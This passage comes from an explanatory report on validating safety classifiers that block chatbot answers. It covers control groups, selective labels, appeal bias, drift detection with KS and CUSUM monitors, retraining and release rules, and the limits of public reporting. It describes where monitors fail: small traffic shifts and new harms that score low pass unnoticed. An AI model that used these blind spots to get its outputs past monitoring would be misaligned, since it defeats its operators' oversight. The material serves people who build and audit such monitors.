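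The operator should compare people who received a block with people in the control group who would have received one, starting from each person's first flag. A comparison of all users would hide nearly any effect, since the classifier never flags most of them. Suppose about 380 harmless users in each group trigger a flag, and a fifth of them would have left the product within a month anyway. The difference between the groups would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the operator would notice a large increase in departures but not a small one.

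A slow rollout also lets harm through. During the four weeks when blocking covers only 10% of accounts, the chatbot still answers about 90% of the requests that the classifier would have blocked. If 55% of the flags are correct, about 4,200 of those answers help with scams. The operator therefore has good reason to expand blocking to half of the accounts, and then to all of them, as soon as the comparison rules out a serious problem.

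Before the first block, the operator should test that blocking can be turned off, because the off switch can fail just as the alert setting did in Wu's trial. The operator can switch the live system from blocking to alerts and send known examples through it to check that answers reach the user again. Turning blocking off shouldn't require a new software release, and whoever is on duty at night needs permission to do it.

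### When a control group is unacceptable

In a control group, the operator delivers answers that its own metric has flagged. This is defensible for most scams, because the existing safeguards still apply and the losses are usually limited, but not for an answer that might help someone build a biological weapon, however much the operator could learn from it.

For such harms, the operator can block every flagged answer and randomise what the user gets instead, which might be a plain refusal, a fallback answer from a weaker model or a quick review by a person. This shows how different responses affect harmless users without giving anyone the dangerous answer. It can't show how those users would have behaved without a block.

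The operator can also compare the weeks before and after the launch, though anything else that changed in the same period will distort the result. For instance, if the block launches with a new model, complaints may rise because of the model. Introducing the block in different regions at different times helps to separate the two effects, but again leaves some regions without the block for a while.

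The operator can estimate false positives by running the classifier on old traffic that a weaker model has already answered. After launch, specialists can review every block instead of a sample. A true control group may still be possible for requests that experts agree couldn't lead to a catastrophe, such as school biology questions.

### The evidence that disappears after a block

In shadow mode, reviewers can read how the conversation continued after a flag. The user might explain that the message is for a novel, or ask how to collect the money. Blocking the output usually removes this evidence, a difficulty researchers call the selective-labels problem. In the usual example, a court that denies a defendant bail never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released.

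Blocking a prompt leaves less evidence than blocking a finished answer. Reviewers can still read a blocked answer, but if the system blocks the prompt, they have to guess what the model would have written. The operator could generate the missing answer later on an isolated system, but for the most dangerous subjects this would create the text that the block is supposed to prevent.

The operator can partly remedy this by continuing to review a random sample of blocked exchanges, as the withdrawal rule requires. As in shadow mode, the operator should mix in other exchanges so that reviewers don't know which ones the system blocked. Reviewers also can't read the explanation that the user would have given next, which probably makes ambiguous requests look worse than they are. The operator can measure this bias during the shadow run by having separate reviewers label the same flagged exchanges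 with and without the later messages.

Appeals recover some of the missing explanations, but only for the blocks that users appeal. Suppose the system blocks 1,000 answers, 450 of them wrongly. If 10% of the users whose answers were wrongly blocked and 4% of the others appeal, staff will receive 45 justified appeals and 22 unjustified ones. Even if staff decide every case correctly, they will overturn 67% of the appealed blocks and 4.5% of all blocks, although 45% of all blocks were wrong.

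The bias is worse if some groups appeal less than others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research suggesting that users may not report problems if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can. The classifier could therefore seem most accurate in a language that has no translated appeal form.

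The operator could also let through a small random share of the answers it would normally block. In the scam example, the lowest-scoring fifth of flags is 60 a day. Letting 5% of these through would give about 84 complete conversations in four weeks, enough to estimate precision in that group to within about 10 percentage points. Each conversation would count as 20 in an estimate for the whole group.

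These exceptions give no information about the other four fifths of blocks, where the operator considers exceptions too risky. The operator also knowingly lets some scams through by making exceptions, so they are unsuitable for grave harms. Precision measured on the exceptions will probably understate the classifier's precision across all blocks, because the exceptions are near the threshold, where flags are more often wrong.

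### Detecting drift

Drift may make a metric that passed in March unreliable by September. The most direct check is to label new exchanges, but Rao and colleagues note that correct labels for live traffic often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Several methods therefore rely on monitoring the metric's scores, which are available immediately.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests one such method on four classifiers. The method stores a reference set of scores from ordinary traffic and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 90% of the reference scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent scores were, the statistic would be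 at least 0.30. The method raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a level it rarely reached on unchanged traffic.

Leong ran 800 tests, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, mostly harmful. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The monitor never missed a change completely, and all of its failures were alarms before the change or on the unchanged stream.

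This test was much easier than live monitoring because all of the traffic changed at once. If only 1% of traffic changes, the expected gap can grow by at most 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from the random variation in 100 scores. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, about 20% of them had to change before the monitor detected at least 80% of cases. The monitor would have no realistic chance of detecting a harm that rose from 10 to 100 exchanges per million.

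CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of the simulated prompts after about 930 steps. Its false alarm rate is harder to assess because, on mixed harmless traffic, it gave false alarms in nearly every stream in one run and in only 6.6% of streams in another. Leong did not reconcile the two results.

Mixed traffic was also a problem for the first method, whose false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including creative writing and code. Setting the alarm level on a representative sample of this mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. Operators should therefore calibrate a drift monitor on their own traffic rather than on the classifier's training data.

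Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms on a busy service. In the main tests, between 2% and 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams triggered an alarm, depending on the classifier. A million exchanges a day would make 2,000 such streams, or roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day at the same rates. Comparing whole days instead of 100 scores at a time would be more practical.

A change in scores also doesn't show that the metric has become less accurate, since a new homework feature might change them without causing any errors. Conversely, scores will hardly change if the classifier gives a new kind of harm the same low scores as ordinary traffic. In one of Leong's tests, most of the harmful prompts scored near zero, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A drift alarm should therefore lead to a review of fresh exchanges, and the weekly review should continue when there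 are no alarms.

Leong also tried to correct for drift without new labels by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the method weighted all the old examples equally, so it made no real correction, and nothing in its output flagged the failure. Compressing the data first helped the two larger classifiers on one kind of change.

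### Replacing a metric that has drifted

An operator who detects drift may want to retrain the metric immediately. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, argue that replacing the old model requires a separate decision, because a drift alarm doesn't show that the new model is better. They studied classifiers that look for attacks in network traffic. Automatic replacement seemed to do harm in some of their experiments, but the new models used preprocessing fitted to the old one and had only a quarter as much training data. When the comparison was fair, the average harm disappeared, and checking each new model before deployment brought no detectable average benefit.

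In one study's 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, deploying every new model never did worse than keeping the old one. This is a reasonable argument against a slow promotion process, but the study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on attacks and the accuracy on harmless traffic. If a blocking metric's false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 0.2%, balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.09 percentage points, even though the metric would block ten times as many harmless requests.

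The security company Sangfor has automated much of the work of updating its guardrail, a small safety classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has updated the guardrail in production since April 2026. When the guardrail fails on a new kind of threat, staff confirm the failure and provide at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. The system then generates training data, retrains the classifier and tests it. The whole round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

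A new version may deploy only if it scores an F1 of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. If it fails in any other way, the system trains the model further. After a second failure, staff take over. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats this way. Each version starts from the same base model, so staff can undo a bad update by returning to the previous version.

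A fixed rule like this is much better than deploying whatever looks good, but it doesn't limit false positives separately. If half of the test cases are harmful, a version that catches all of them could wrongly flag about 10.5% of the harmless ones and still score 95. The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so losses could build up over several rounds. That doesn't seem to have happened here. After six updates, none of the guardrail's scores on six general benchmarks had fallen by more than about 0.3 points, and most had risen.

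New versions must also pass a release review. Ming and colleagues describe the deployment without saying what the reviewers check, so it is unclear whether anyone measures false positives on ordinary customer traffic before an update takes effect.

### Changes that reopen the validation

An operator may also have to repeat the promotion test even if the metric hasn't changed, because the earlier results apply to a particular model, policy and product.

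| What changed | Why the old results may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Answers may be longer or differently worded, and a probe's input changes. A more capable model can also make each miss more harmful | The costs behind the threshold, the recall test and the shadow run; a probe may also need retraining |
| Policy | The old labels follow the old definition of harm | Labelling of the test cases, then the whole promotion test |
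| Product | A new feature, such as file uploads, brings in material that the trial didn't contain | False-positive rates by group and a shadow run on the new traffic |
| Threshold only | The scores are the same, but different exchanges cross the line | Recall, and a review of exchanges between the old and new thresholds |

If a block prevents serious harm, switching it off for a month every time the model changes would be unwise. The operator can reduce the uncertainty before release by having the new model answer a sample of old prompts and scoring the answers. Old prompts don't test how users will behave with the new model, because users may ask it for things the old one couldn't do. After release, the operator can keep the block on and review more of the blocked answers than usual for the first few weeks.

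### What outsiders can check

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring online services to publish error rates. Article 15 requires them to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. Platforms must also report how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints. Under Article 20, they can't decide these complaints using automation alone.

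These rules are less informative than they sound. The Act doesn't define accuracy as precision or recall, and the keyword filter that Wei and colleagues tested was nearly 95% accurate but missed two thirds of the toxic comments. The Act's definition of content moderation also refers to material that users provide, so it isn't clear that a company has to report errors in blocking a chatbot's own answers.

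US government work in this area is voluntary and mostly at an early stage. A March 2026 survey by Rao and colleagues, which draws on 87 papers and three workshops, describes problems but doesn't set a standard. It reports a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring AI after release. Workshop participants wanted performance baselines with "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. The survey also cites a complaint that developers publish little about how they respond to policy violations or whether users can appeal.

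In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published more specific advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, one of which is to validate and secure monitors. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told federal agencies to change the term.)

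NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from 2 November, lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that this could include new advice on what AI operators should log. NIST has also drafted templates for public documentation of AI systems, which were open for comment until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The templates aren't yet a standard, but NIST plans to send the final draft to a standards organisation.

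For now, outsiders depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI published the precision and recall of its GPT-5.3-Codex cybersecurity monitor on deliberately difficult material. Anthropic published how often its weapons classifiers flagged live traffic, and two error rates for the Claude Code gate. These figures are useful, but none shows how a blocking metric's false-positive rate differs between languages.

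Outsiders can send harmless questions to a product and count the refusals, as seconds0 did with Fable 5, but they can't estimate precision or recall on real traffic this way. A company could make its claims easier to judge by publishing the promotion test, the number of failed trials and the full counts from the successful one. Readers would still have to trust the company's labels unless an independent reviewer drew and relabeled a random sample of exchanges, including unblocked ones.
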